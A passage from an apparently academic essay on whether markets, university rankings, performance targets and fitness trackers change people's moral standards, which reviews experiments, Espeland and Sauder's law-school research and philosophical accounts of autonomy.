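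Part of the effect of repetition comes from how both teams measured it. They classified people by the lowest price they accepted in any round. Someone with a 10% chance of giving in during each round has about a 65% chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds, even if their morals don't change. The measure cannot explain the whole effect, because about 57% of people in both ten-round versions were still willing to accept 10 francs or less when the researchers used each person's median price. Bartling and colleagues suggest that some people treated a good choice in one round as permission for a worse one later, but they did not design the experiment to test this.

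These studies also measure behaviour more directly than standards. Bartling and colleagues asked a separate group how most people would judge someone who took 20 francs and let the donation go, and 61 of the 62 expected others to call it socially inappropriate. Many of those who took the money probably knew this and gave in to temptation while still thinking it wrong. Neither experiment tested whether participants came to believe that there was nothing wrong with what they did.

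Bartling and colleagues point out that a market might still do harm in other settings. In the broadest test so far, published in 2023, Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and many other researchers ran 45 experiments on competition and moral behaviour with about 18,000 participants. On average, competition made people behave slightly worse, but the size of the effect varied a good deal with the design of the experiment. Competition is only one feature of markets, but this variation is a reason not to generalise from a single experiment with mice or donations.

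These experiments were also all short. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), Sandel believes that people's capacity for benevolence grows with practice and that public spirit may "atrophy with disuse". If he is right, the damage might appear only after people have spent years paying for things they used to do for one another, so an hour-long experiment would not detect it.

### Which standards markets strengthen

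Evidence from whole societies covers longer periods, and some of it favours markets. A 2010 study by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues compared societies that differ in market integration, the extent to which people depend on buying and selling. According to Bartling and colleagues' summary, concern for fairness is stronger where market integration is higher. The economist Herbert Gintis, who worked on a study of fairness in small societies, uses similar results to argue against Sandel in Boston Review's *Giving Economists Their Due*. He adds that movements for religious tolerance, gender equality and democracy have triumphed only in societies with market economies.

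Trade may well encourage fairness, because people who regularly deal with strangers need to trust them, but the evidence is correlational. People who already treat strangers fairly may find it easier to trade, or something else may cause both. Henrich and colleagues also examined religion and community size, which can vary with trade. Gintis's argument about social movements has the same weakness, since market societies also differ from others in wealth, education and much else.

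Even if the link is causal, it does not contradict Sandel as directly as Gintis suggests. Treating a stranger fairly in an exchange is one standard, and helping someone without expecting payment is another. A society could become better at the first while it became worse at the second. Something like this may have happened on a small scale in Haifa, if the changed-norm account is right. A parent who paid her 10 shekels could think that she was being fair, because she no longer took a teacher's time for nothing, while she also lost the feeling that she ought to spare the teacher the wait. (The money went to the centre's owner, so the teacher might not have agreed that it was fair.)

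"Money corrupts" and "money civilises" are both too general. There is some evidence that trade strengthens fairness between strangers, and that a small price can weaken a sense of obligation under some conditions. The evidence doesn't establish that markets generally make people care less about harm to others. The effect of a price also varies, since charging parents for being late had opposite results in Haifa and Asnières-sur-Seine.

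## Evidence that rankings, trackers and targets change what people care about

The experiments on markets mostly measured what people did, which left unclear whether anyone's moral standards had changed. Research on rankings, trackers and performance targets has the same problem. A law school that starts to favour applicants with high test scores may be protecting its income, gaming a ranking, or acting on a new idea of what makes a good student. Its admissions figures would look much the same in each case.

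### How to tell a changed standard from a response to incentives

An admissions officer at a law school might give test scores far more weight after a magazine begins ranking the school. Her dean may have told her to, or she may be paying more attention to scores because every report she reads now starts with them. Her standard has changed only if she has come to believe that high scorers make better lawyers.

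To find out whether a ranking has changed what a law school admissions officer cares about, researchers could watch her choose when the ranking can't reward her, for example by asking her to help pick students for a new, unranked school abroad. They could also wait until the ranking ends and see whom she admits a few years later. Or they could ask her about cases the ranking never covered, such as which of her retired colleagues was the best lawyer. If she asks for their 1975 admissions test scores, the ranking has probably changed how she judges lawyers.

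| Why she favours high scorers | Choosing for an unranked school | A few years after the ranking ends | Judging retired lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure or gaming | Returns to her old criteria | Returns to her old criteria | Uses her old criteria |
| Scores catch her attention | Returns to her old criteria once she thinks about it | Drifts back to her old criteria | Uses her old criteria |
| Changed standard | Still favours high scorers | Still favours high scorers | Asks about their scores |

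Real evidence is rarely this clear, because people may keep up a habit after its purpose has gone or keep acting on something they learned. The parents in Haifa who still arrived late after the day-care fine ended may have been acting on what they had learned. The officer may also have always liked high scorers, so a researcher needs to know what she thought before the ranking, or what similar officers without a ranking think.

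In *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973), Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, they put the pens out again without offering a certificate. The children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, while the other two groups spent 17% or 18%.

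The promise had therefore changed what the children chose even when they had nothing to gain. They had lost some of their interest in drawing, which is different from coming to care about certificates. A metric could similarly weaken someone's existing standard without replacing it.

### How Espeland and Sauder studied law schools

*U.S. News & World Report* began ranking American universities annually in 1988 and added graduate schools, including law schools, in 1990. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder chose law schools for the best-known study of how rankings affect the people being ranked. Espeland explains in *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), an interview about the research, that the rankings were still new enough for long-serving staff to remember life without them. She and Sauder interviewed more than 200 people,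 including deans, admissions and careers staff, and students.

Interviews are a good way to learn how people explain their decisions, but these relied on memory to compare the present with the past. The researchers also couldn't study every school they wanted, because some praised the work but refused to be studied.

In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Espeland and Sauder use "reactivity" for the way people change their behaviour because someone is evaluating, observing or measuring them. They identify two mechanisms behind it, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration.

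A ranking is a self-fulfilling prophecy when people make it true by acting on it. Law schools' scores are so close that a trivial change can move a school several places. *Reverse Engineering and Emotional Attachments as Mechanisms Mediating the Effects of Quantification* (Espeland, 2016) mentions an edition in which six schools tied for 34th place. If strong applicants then choose a rival that has overtaken the school, its next class will have lower test scores, and a difference that began as statistical noise will have become real. Professors told Espeland and Sauder that rankings affect research in a similar way. Students edit most American law journals, and professors believe that these editors judge an article partly by the rank of its author's school. A professor at a low-ranked school then finds it harder to publish well, which does not help the school's reputation.

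Commensuration means putting different qualities on one scale. *U.S. News* used a single formula for every law school, including those that aimed to train public servants or to admit people the profession had long excluded. Espeland says the formula penalized such schools for doing well at what they intended to do. Commensuration also made people within a school comparable. A dean could compare how much the admissions office and the careers office had each contributed to the school's rank, although the two do quite different work.

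The single scale also removed what Espeland calls useful ambiguity. One administrator recalled that in any discipline about 50 schools used to think they were in the top 20. Many could make a believable case because each could emphasise the qualities it cared about most. After the rankings appeared, a school could still value those qualities, but it could no longer easily persuade outsiders that they made it one of the best.

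Espeland now thinks the reactivity framework gives too little weight to how numbers help produce what they measure, which is close to Dahler-Larsen's idea of constitutive effects. Neither mechanism requires anyone's values to change. A dean who thinks the ranking is nonsense can still lose applicants to a higher-ranked rival, and the formula will still compare her school with others.

### What the rankings did to deans and their schools

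Nearly all the law schools that Espeland and Sauder studied reverse-engineered their rank to find the components they could most easily change, then worked on those. Some offered scholarships to applicants with high test scores, and some encouraged applications from people they expected to reject, which lowered their acceptance rate. Schools commonly counted any job, however menial, as a successful placement, and hired their own unemployed graduates until they had reported their figures.

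Many law schools also took in large numbers of transfer students in the second year, because those students' grades and test scores did not count towards the ranking. This practice is close to a natural test of whether admissions standards had changed. A school that had come to believe in high scores would want them in its second-year students too. Schools instead seem to have relaxed the requirement for students who were left out of the ranking, which suggests that they were gaming it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because schools may have had other reasons to admit transfer students, who bring tuition fees and have a year of law school grades to show what they can do.

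Espeland thinks people are more likely to manipulate a number when they consider it illegitimate and when the underlying goal is hard to reach within the reporting period. For example, a school's reputation takes many years to improve, but the ranking comes out annually. On this account, gaming suggests that people don't believe the number tracks quality. Their standards may still have changed, because a dean who had come to care about rank for its own sake would also be happy to inflate it.

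Most deans had not reached that point. They called the rankings "loathsome" and an "assault", and one compared them to a cockroach. A former dean of four schools thought it was especially bad to encourage people to act dishonourably in a place meant to teach an honourable profession. Many were embarrassed by how much of their time the rankings took. People who felt this way still had another standard for their work and believed they were falling short of it.

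Some of them still felt drawn in. One new dean described asking a colleague whether the teaching budget included endowment money, which would help the school's score, and then realising, "Oh God, I'm getting the disease." Espeland calls this seduction. People start gaming a ranking they despise, enjoy outsmarting it, and become invested in winning before they notice. Austin Parrish, dean of Indiana University's Maurer School of Law, said that deans who rail against the rankings "celebrate pretty hard when they move up". One dean received crystal numerals at a retirement party to mark the school's rise of one place.

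Wanting to win is weaker evidence of a changed standard than it may seem, because Nguyen's striving players also want badly to win, but only while the game lasts. The dean who spoke of a disease saw her new interest in the ranking as something wrong with her. The ranking affected her attention and feelings, but she did not approve of caring about it. It is unknown whether it would have continued to affect her after she left the job.

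Interviewees can also understate how much they care about rankings. The dean of one elite school told the researchers that its trustees celebrated good results and didn't "burn down the house" over bad ones. Faculty members there said that he was obsessed with the rankings and "went crazy" trying to repair a drop of one or two places. He might have been deliberately hiding his concern, or he might sincerely have held one standard in conversation and applied another at work, as in Nguyen's application capture.

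A school's standards can also change when its staff are replaced. Sauder says that associate deans, who had to gather the admissions and employment figures, knew of colleagues who had lost their jobs because the numbers were too low. People who were good at managing numbers were taking over these posts. Candidates for deanships were also asked in interviews how they would handle the rankings or the school's reputation. A school could therefore come to pursue its rank wholeheartedly without anyone there changing their values, because people who cared about other things had left or were never hired.

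This kind of selection could also explain a difference between generations of deans. Many deans in the study had worked both before and after the rankings arrived. Sauder wonders whether newer deans, who know from the start that rankings are part of the job, question them less, but he says this needs further research. Espeland suspects that newer deans feel less angst but still think the measures are poor and the time spent on them is wasted. If she is right, deans have grown used to the rankings but have not adopted them as their standard for a good school.

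### Whether applicants came to value rank itself

Most law schools ignored the rankings until administrators noticed that prospective students were using them. Deans who tried to resist found they could not control how people chose a school. In *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006), Sauder and Ryon Lancaster found that changes in a school's rank affected how many people applied and how many of those it accepted went on to enrol.

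Nguyen uses this research as evidence of value capture. The applicants' behaviour fits his account, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that applicants want good jobs and know employers look at rank. Some law firms did begin to use the rankings in hiring. When one school fell, its students told the dean that they saw no reason to suffer in their job prospects and salaries, and she invested in areas that would earn points in the rankings. The students' worry about jobs and pay would give them a reason to care about rank even if they thought it measured nothing.

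Espeland also reports that applicants talk openly about trading a school's status against scholarship money. If a person would accept a lower rank for a large enough scholarship, rank doesn't dominate her reasoning in the way Nguyen's definition requires. Other applicants never formed any idea of a good school beyond its rank. Their behaviour could result from what Nguyen calls shortcut capture, but we could establish that only by knowing how they would have chosen without a ranking.

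A better test would offer applicants pairs of law schools with the same cost, location, teaching and job prospects but different ranks. Applicants who wanted rank only to help their careers should be almost indifferent between them. Interviews can't easily separate this motive from wanting rank for its own sake, because higher-ranked schools also tend to lead to better jobs.

### What changed after schools withdrew

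In the 2021 interview, Espeland saw no sign that anything would seriously disrupt the rankings. In November 2022 Yale Law School, which *U.S. News* had ranked first every year, announced it would stop giving the magazine data. Harvard followed the same day, and more than 40 law schools had withdrawn by early 2023. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, said the rankings discouraged schools from supporting careers in public service and from giving financial aid to the students who most needed it.

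*U.S. News* kept ranking the schools that had left, using data that the American Bar Association, their accreditor, requires them to publish. It also revised its formula in 2023. The table compares the new weights with those Espeland described in 2016 and applies both to two invented schools, with each component scored out of 100.

| Component | Earlier weight | Weight in 2023 | School A | School B |
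|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation among academics, lawyers and judges | 40% | 25% | 90 | 70 |
| Selectivity (test scores, grades, acceptance rate) | 25% | 10% | 90 | 70 |
| Graduates' employment and bar exam results | 20% | 58% | 70 | 90 |
| Faculty and library resources | 15% | 7% | 80 | 80 |
| Total with the earlier weights | | | 84.5 | 75.5 |
| Total with the 2023 weights | | | 77.7 | 82.3 |

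School A is nine points ahead under the earlier formula and almost five behind under the later one, although nothing has changed at either school. (The magazine's real calculation standardises the scores first.)

The withdrawals are some evidence that law school leaders had kept standards of their own. Gerken could say what the ranking left out, and she withdrew Yale because of it. But Yale had little to lose, since applicants and employers would have admired it without a ranking. A school in 80th place would have taken a bigger risk. The boycott also can't show what happens when a metric disappears, because the ranking continued. Yale shared first place with Stanford in the 2023 edition, and in 2025 *U.S. News* was still ranking schools that had withdrawn.

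*U.S. News* has also continued to revise its separate ranking of whole universities. According to The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton loses No. 1 spot on U.S. News ranking after 15 years* (2026), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) replaced Princeton in first place in September 2026, after the magazine added an "earnings by major" factor.

Revisions like this one could help researchers find out what applicants value. Someone who uses the ranking as information can decide whether the new factor, graduates' earnings, matters to her. If it doesn't, she has no reason to think less of Princeton than she did the year before. An applicant who cares little about earnings but now considers MIT the better university simply because it comes first has let the magazine choose her standard. Researchers couldn't tell from application numbers alone which kind of applicant was responding, so they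 would have to ask people what they cared about before the formula changed.

### The surrogation experiments

Accounting researchers have studied a similar problem, called surrogation, in the laboratory, where they can control how people are paid. Surrogation means treating a measure as if it were the goal it was chosen to represent. For example, a manager responsible for customer satisfaction may start to act as though the score on a satisfaction survey were customer satisfaction.

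*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on how pay affects people's tendency to treat a measure as if it were the goal itself. The experiments drew on the theory of attribute substitution, which holds that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager considering whether customers are satisfied might instead consider this month's survey score. As the researchers predicted, people were more likely to make this substitution when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several measures of the same goal. Seeing several measures give conflicting results at times may help a manager remember that none of them is the goal itself.

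The same three researchers then looked at managers' involvement in strategy, in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013). People who chose the strategy surrogated less. To the researchers' surprise, people who deliberated about the strategy without choosing it did not. Someone who has picked a goal may remember better what the measure is for, or may feel more responsible for reaching it. If the result applies outside the laboratory, a company that consults its staff about a strategy and then decides without them should not expect the consultation to protect them from surrogation. (Whether such participation also makes a change of standard legitimate is a separate matter.)

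A later experiment shows how hard it is to tell surrogation from an ordinary response to pay. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, recruited 80 online workers to play the manager of a city's water treatment plant. To cut costs, a consultant had proposed nine alternatives to the chemicals the plant used. All kept water quality within the acceptable range, but the ones that saved more money also made the water worse, which could seriously harm very young, old or sick residents. Half the participants received a fixed payment worth $5, and the other half received 20% of the savings, converted from the experiment's currency into dollars.

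Akinyele measured surrogation by the number of the alternative each participant chose, with higher numbers meaning more surrogation. The average was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, a difference of about one standard deviation, which is large for a psychological experiment. He also told half the participants that the city council was controlling and the rest that it was flexible, expecting more surrogation under a controlling council. The averages were 6.03 for the controlling council and 5.58 for the flexible one, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

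The large effect of pay is hard to interpret because the bonus rewarded the same choice that counted as surrogation. A participant could believe throughout that safe water mattered more than savings and still pick a cheaper treatment, since she would earn more and no real person would drink the water. Akinyele allows that managers may surrogate consciously because they have no incentive to look beyond their targets. By the usual definition of gaming, people who do this have kept their standard. Akinyele could have tested whether the bonus changed anyone's view of a good treatment plant by having the same people choose again for a fixed fee or advise another city.

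In the most recent study, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024) scanned people's brains while they read phrases describing measures or strategic objectives. Some brain regions respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones, and these regions also responded more to measures than to objectives. Other regions showed the reverse in both comparisons. People may therefore process a measure much as they process a concrete word, which fits the idea that measures are easier to think about than objectives.

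Black and colleagues also found that surrogation was lower when brain activity was greater and response times were longer. They conclude that thinking harder can reduce surrogation. But this is a correlation, so people who were less inclined to surrogate for some other reason may also have taken longer to respond. The finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2013 result, because discussing a strategy in advance differs from thinking carefully while making a decision.

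If a little more thought stops people from surrogating, they probably still hold their original standard and had lost sight of it. A manager who had come to value survey scores for their own sake would give the same answer after thinking for longer. The theory behind the experiments also supports this interpretation, since attribute substitution is a mistake about which question one is answering. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that measures, especially single ones tied to pay, can displace goals from people's decisions, but little evidence that the goals themselves change. Repeating such mistakes for years might still change people's standards.

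### What tracking does to enjoyment

When people receive bonuses for meeting a metric, it is hard to tell whether the number itself influences them. *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), by consumer researcher Jordan Etkin, reports six experiments that avoided this problem by measuring people's activities without rewarding the results. Participants did things such as colouring, walking and reading, and some of them could see how much they had done.

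Measuring an activity, such as walking or reading, made people do more of it but could also make them enjoy it less. Etkin argues that a count draws attention to output, which makes something enjoyable feel like work. Measurement could also leave people less happy and less willing to continue the activity. As with the children and their certificates, the effect could reach beyond the measured task.

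Nobody paid the participants for a higher count, so ordinary incentives do not explain why they did more. The number itself gave them a goal. But this is weak evidence that it became their standard. Someone who judged a walk by its number of steps should be pleased to have walked further, and these people were less pleased. In Nguyen's terms, their lower enjoyment was a sign that the goal fitted them badly, and a person who noticed it could have dropped the goal. The experiments do support his worry that people may follow a number for a time even when doing so makes an activity less rewarding.

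The experiments were also brief, and unlike most people who buy a tracker, the participants had not chosen to measure themselves. Owners who hate being counted can stop using the device, so long-term users probably mind it less. Etkin's explanation also applies best to things people do for fun. A patient who walks because her doctor told her to already thinks of walking as a task, and a count may encourage her without making it less enjoyable.

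In *I Track, Therefore I Walk* (2019), Christiane Attig and Thomas Franke surveyed people who used trackers. Some reported feeling less motivated to be active when they didn't have their tracker with them, which Attig and Franke call a dependency effect. The young Australian woman who wondered whether to finish her walk after forgetting to start her app had a similar reaction. A survey of users can't establish that trackers caused the dependence, since people who struggle to motivate themselves may be more likely to buy one.

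The dependency effect also makes it harder to judge people's standards by what they do after a metric is gone. If the admissions officer's standard had changed, she would keep choosing high scorers after the ranking ended. But a walker who had come to care only about recorded steps would walk less without her tracker, because the steps would no longer count. A walker who still cared about her health but relied on the tracker as a reminder might walk less too.

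Asking both women about someone else's exercise would be more informative. Suppose a friend spent a week hiking, slept well, came home happy and recorded nothing. The woman who needs reminders would probably think the friend had an excellent week, while the one who cares only about recorded steps would probably think much of it was wasted.

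## Testing a change by the person's autonomy

If researchers established that a walker now cares only about recorded steps, they would know that her standard had changed, but not whether the change was bad. One way to decide is to ask whether the new standard is her own. By this test, a change is corrupt if the new standard isn't the person's own and legitimate if it is, even if other people find it silly.

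Hardly anyone invents her own standards, so a standard must be able to count as a person's own even if it came from someone else. The philosopher John Christman opens *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) by accepting that nobody is self-made and that our values come from many influences. He and others have looked for a relation between a person and her values that makes those values hers.

Two invented cases show how much the answers differ. Dana bought a step counter because she knew a visible score would push her to walk. Three years later she judges her days mostly by her step count, often skips dinner with friends to finish her steps, and is glad to be this way. Marcus is applying to law schools in order of their *U.S. News* rank and has never asked himself what else he might want from a legal education.

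### Whether people want the desires they have

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to the desires people have about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on that craving. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts against that second desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Frankfurt's mature view is that a desire is autonomous when the person wholeheartedly identifies with it.

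Dana passes this test easily because she wants to walk and likes wanting to. The law school dean would fail it, because she noticed her growing interest in the ranking and thought she was catching a disease. This result is awkward for anyone using the test to find corruption. Dana feels no conflict because she has lost her old standard, which the dean still had, so agreement between a person's desires may only mean that the change is complete.

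Marcus has no view about his desire for rank. Frankfurt called a creature with no preferences about which desires move it a "wanton", and Marcus is a wanton about law schools, though perhaps about nothing else. But he would probably pass the autonomy test as soon as somebody asked him about the desire. He would say that he wants to want the best school, and by "best" he would mean the highest ranked.

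The standard objection to Frankfurt is that a hypnotist could implant both a desire and the higher-order approval of it. The victim would meet Frankfurt's condition but hardly seem autonomous. Some philosophers instead require coherence across all of a person's desires and principles. Christman replies that brainwashers could produce a coherent set too, and that their victim might build a coherent life on it.

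### Whether people would reject how a desire arose

Christman therefore looks at a desire's history. Mele (1993) quotes his three conditions for autonomy in *History and Personal Autonomy*. The first is that the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. The second is that her lack of resistance is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. The third is that her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception. In later work, Christman asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on how it arose, that is, whether she would judge it negatively or react against it emotionally.

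Dana did attend to the start of the process, but all she welcomed was walking more. Suppose the weight she gave to steps then crept up from 0.2 to 0.9, as the treadmill convert's did. She might never have objected if someone had asked her each month about the latest small rise, but she might have returned the device if someone had shown her the whole change in advance, including the dinners. Christman's conditions do not specify how much of the process we should imagine her looking at, and the verdict on her case depends on that.

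Marcus might learn how the magazine's formula produced his ambition, and how little separates many of the schools it ranks. Christman's test counts against his standard if this embarrasses him, but may not if he shrugs. Paul Benson objects to Christman on this point with the example of a college student who does well and has many friends but feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She learned the norms of fashion so thoroughly that she wouldn't have resisted them even if she had watched herself learning them. Marcus is in a similar position because he has no other standard from which to object.

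Christman's second condition could answer Benson. If Nguyen's theory of value collapse is right, the ranking inhibits reflection, so Marcus's shrug doesn't show that his change was autonomous. But there is little evidence for the theory, so we don't know whether rankings have this effect on applicants.

Mele also noticed that the rationality requirement covers only reflection on how a desire developed. Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted it to cover the present as well. This amendment matters for metrics. Nguyen mentions people who pursue step counts even when it hurts their knees, and one of them may have had excellent reasons to adopt her target but now have no reason to keep it.

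### Whether people's circumstances leave them free

Feminist philosophers developed relational accounts of autonomy, partly in reaction to the ideal of a self-sufficient man who owes nothing to anyone. In the broad sense, an account is relational if it only includes the idea that upbringing and relationships affect people's ability to think for themselves. In stronger versions, certain social conditions are part of autonomy itself. Serene Khader explains in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) that Marina Oshana requires autonomous people to have access to a wide range of rights and options, and Natalie Stoljar requires them to be able to break oppressive norms without loss.

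Dana can take her tracker off and lose nothing, so she counts as autonomous. She would be less free to do so if her insurance payments depended on her steps. Marcus may hurt his job prospects by ignoring the ranking, because some law firms use it in hiring. It is debatable whether this makes him non-autonomous, since philosophers designed these accounts of autonomy for people in much worse positions, such as slaves and wives who depend on violent husbands.

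The bigger problem is that the verdict would be the same for Marcus's roommate, even if he thought the ranking was nonsense and applied to the same schools just to get a job. They have the same options and face the same penalties, but only Marcus has adopted rank as his standard. Accounts of this kind are useful for assessing a person's situation, but they don't show whether a metric has corrupted his values.

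Andrea Westlund's version is closer to the person's own thinking. She allows that people can autonomously accept norms that subordinate them, provided they are answerable to others for accepting them. Dana might take a friend's complaint about the dinners seriously and explain why walking matters more to her, while Marcus could say only that one school is ranked above another. But metrics make this condition harder to apply, because they give people a ready justification that most others will accept.

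### Sour grapes and other adapted preferences

Bad circumstances can also change what people want. In the fable behind Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians, who judge outcomes by how well they satisfy people's wants. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, then on this view he loses nothing by being kept from them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

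Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. For Elster, the fox adapts unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less has not been fooled in this way. Ben Colburn argues that the fault is covert influence, which works only while the person is unaware of it. *Colburn on covert influences* (2011) replies that his argument does not show that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly. Objecting to all such preferences does seem too strong, since many people could not say why they like the music they do.

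Metrics produce something like sour grapes when they close off an option and people then stop valuing it. Nguyen gives a slightly fictionalised account of a campaign to defend the humanities at his university. The departments needed a few targets that a changing group of representatives could track for years, so they chose 5% more faculty posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen also wanted to push for creative work, but nobody had a usable measure of it. If his colleagues later concluded that creativity had never mattered much in hiring, their change of mind would resemble sour grapes. Yet they debated the targets, agreed to them and approved of the result, and Nguyen admits that we can't quite say the values aren't their own.

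Dana's case is different because the score drew her towards walking without putting anything else out of reach. Her friends still invite her to dinner. Marcus is closer to a second kind of adaptive preference, which comes from lifelong habit. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who thought her husband's violence was painful and bad but simply part of a woman's lot. Marcus's troubles are trivial beside hers, but unlike the fox, neither of them gave up an earlier preference, since no alternative had ever seemed open to them.

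Khader has argued for years against describing people like Vasanti as lacking autonomy. Her 2011 book, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, defines adaptive preferences in terms of harm. They are inconsistent with basic flourishing, and people form them in conditions that are bad for it and might change them after scrutiny and exposure to better conditions. Outsiders often see such preferences where there are none, sometimes because they assume that someone who makes the best of a bad situation prefers it to every alternative. Khader calls this mistake "psychologizing the structural".

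Her essay *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* describes a teenage girl who accepts the husband her parents propose because girls who finish school can't find decent jobs. She may dream of a career and still judge, correctly, that marriage is safer. If outsiders decide her choice isn't autonomous, they have little reason to ask why she made it, and they may force her to stay in school without offering her another way out of poverty.

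The reviewer objects that this argument draws a conclusion about what autonomy is from premises about what is useful or decent to say. People might lack autonomy even if telling them so did harm. Khader answers in the 2020 paper that autonomy is a technical term whose purpose is largely to limit paternalism, so philosophers may choose between definitions by how well they serve that purpose. I don't expect this to satisfy someone who thinks there is a fact about whether a preference is a person's own.

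But it explains why she is wary of any definition that makes it easier to overrule people.

Her warning applies to the students who told their dean that a fall in the ranking would hurt their job prospects. Calling them captured would mistake their bad situation for a change in their standards. Dana doesn't fit Khader's definition either, because she walks too much and misses some dinners but hasn't lost basic flourishing. Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, concludes that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of the good. If that is right, a critic of Dana's new standard has to say what good she has lost, regardless of whose standard it is.

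### Nguyen's doubts and the case of the Fitbit

An early version of Nguyen's paper argued that value capture is harmful because it violates autonomy. He reports that the argument "could not survive contact" with the literature on relational autonomy, especially feminist criticism of idealised pictures of autonomous people. He needed a condition that would rule out willing capture but still allow the values people take from families and friends. Partly for this reason, his published argument relies on tailoring, though he leaves open whether a more refined argument from autonomy could work.

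*My Fitbit Thinks I Can Do Better!* (Owens and Cribb, 2017) distinguishes procedural autonomy, which concerns how people deliberate and decide, from substantive-relational autonomy, which concerns whether they have real opportunities to act on their decisions. Fitness trackers can help people deliberate by giving them information and encouragement, but they do little to give people opportunities to act. A woman with two jobs may learn from her tracker that she needs more exercise but have no free evening for it. Owens and Cribb worry that people in her position will become anxious and blame themselves.

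Owens and Cribb also doubt that trackers always help people deliberate. Some watches prompt users with "Time to stand!", and a diet app called Forksy lets friends comment on a user's poor food choices. Such prompts have the authority of medicine but also serve the manufacturer's commercial aims, which may not match what the user wants on reflection. Nguyen credits Owens and Cribb only with the point about opportunity and presents the threat to deliberation as his own addition, but they had already argued for both.

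### When a metric increases self-control

Before Dana had a tracker, she often wanted to walk after dinner but stayed on the sofa. On Frankfurt's account, she was less autonomous on those evenings because she acted on a desire she didn't want to act on. Nguyen accepts that people use Fitbits, or Duolingo's points and levels, to overcome weakness of will, and that succeeding can make them more autonomous. An objection to metrics that ignored this would also apply to alarm clocks, which people use for the same reason.

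Owens and Cribb quote at length from the essayist David Sedaris, whose experience with a Fitbit shows how a device that helps someone can stop helping. In his first weeks with it, he would get back to his hotel, find that he had taken 12,000 steps, and go out for another 3,000. If he wanted better health through exercise, they write, the device supported his autonomy. He eventually reached 60,000 steps a day, or twenty-five and a half miles, which takes more than eight hours at three miles an hour. When the Fitbit died, he felt free at first, but then decided that walking was pointless if nothing counted the steps, and within five hours he ordered a replacement by express delivery.

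Sedaris is a humorist and may be exaggerating, but his Fitbit seems to have served his purpose when he was walking 15,000 steps a day and to have replaced it by the time he reached 60,000. Self-control means that a person's considered aim governs what he does, so a tracker increases it only while he can use that aim to decide when to stop. By the end, Sedaris was wondering why some people let a Fitbit rule their lives, yet he still couldn't go a day without one. Frankfurt's account handles this stage well because Sedaris had come to doubt the desire that was moving him, but it would have counted him as autonomous if he had lost that doubt and kept walking.

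### Between approving captives and condemning apprentices

On Uma Narayan's thin account of autonomy, a choice is autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious impairment or outright coercion. Dana and Marcus both meet these conditions, as does almost everyone whose standards a metric has changed, including the energetic capitalist who lives for money. Such an account protects people from interference, but it can't separate corrupt changes from legitimate ones, because nearly all of them count as autonomous.

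Thicker accounts of autonomy rule out more changes, including some that look acceptable. A novice carpenter, for example, takes her master's standards on trust because she can't yet see why a joint is bad, and medical students absorb rules that they would face serious consequences for breaking. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* argues that Oshana's and Westlund's theories, which centre on self-government, cannot make sense of participants in Egypt's Women's Mosque Movement, who aim to perfect their moral capacity. Khader argues that if socialisation always undermined autonomy, it would be unclear why anyone should value autonomy.

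Diana Meyers's work suggests a middle position between the two. She treats autonomy as a set of skills, including introspection and imagination, for discovering, defining and directing oneself. She doesn't limit which ways of life people may choose with these skills. A change of standard would then be suspect if it damaged the skills or took hold without the person using them. The carpenter obeys at first, but good training gives her the judgement to disagree with her master later. Nguyen's friend likewise hoped that his love of jazz would eventually differ from hers.

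A religious standard can also pass this test. Narayan describes the Pirzadi, a community of Sufi women in India who veil in public and live in relative seclusion. They recognise that this limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty and standing that veiling signifies. They can say more about what they give up for their standard than Marcus can about his. He could learn what he would be giving up by visiting a few schools, talking to their graduates and imagining the different careers each school leads to. If he still wanted the highest rank after that, it would be hard to deny that the standard was his.

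Looking at skills does not settle every case. Meyers and Marilyn Friedman both treat autonomy as a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much is enough. Some people also choose a life that will weaken their independence, such as life in a strict religious order, because they value other things more. Christman goes further, saying that for any process that supposedly subverts autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way.

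Dana may also pass this test, if she has thought about the dinners, pictured her life without the tracker and kept her standard. Defenders of content-neutral accounts can accept this because they distinguish governing oneself from governing oneself well. If she passes, nobody would be entitled to take her tracker away, but her friends could still be right that she gave up something better for her steps.

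## Testing a change by reflective endorsement

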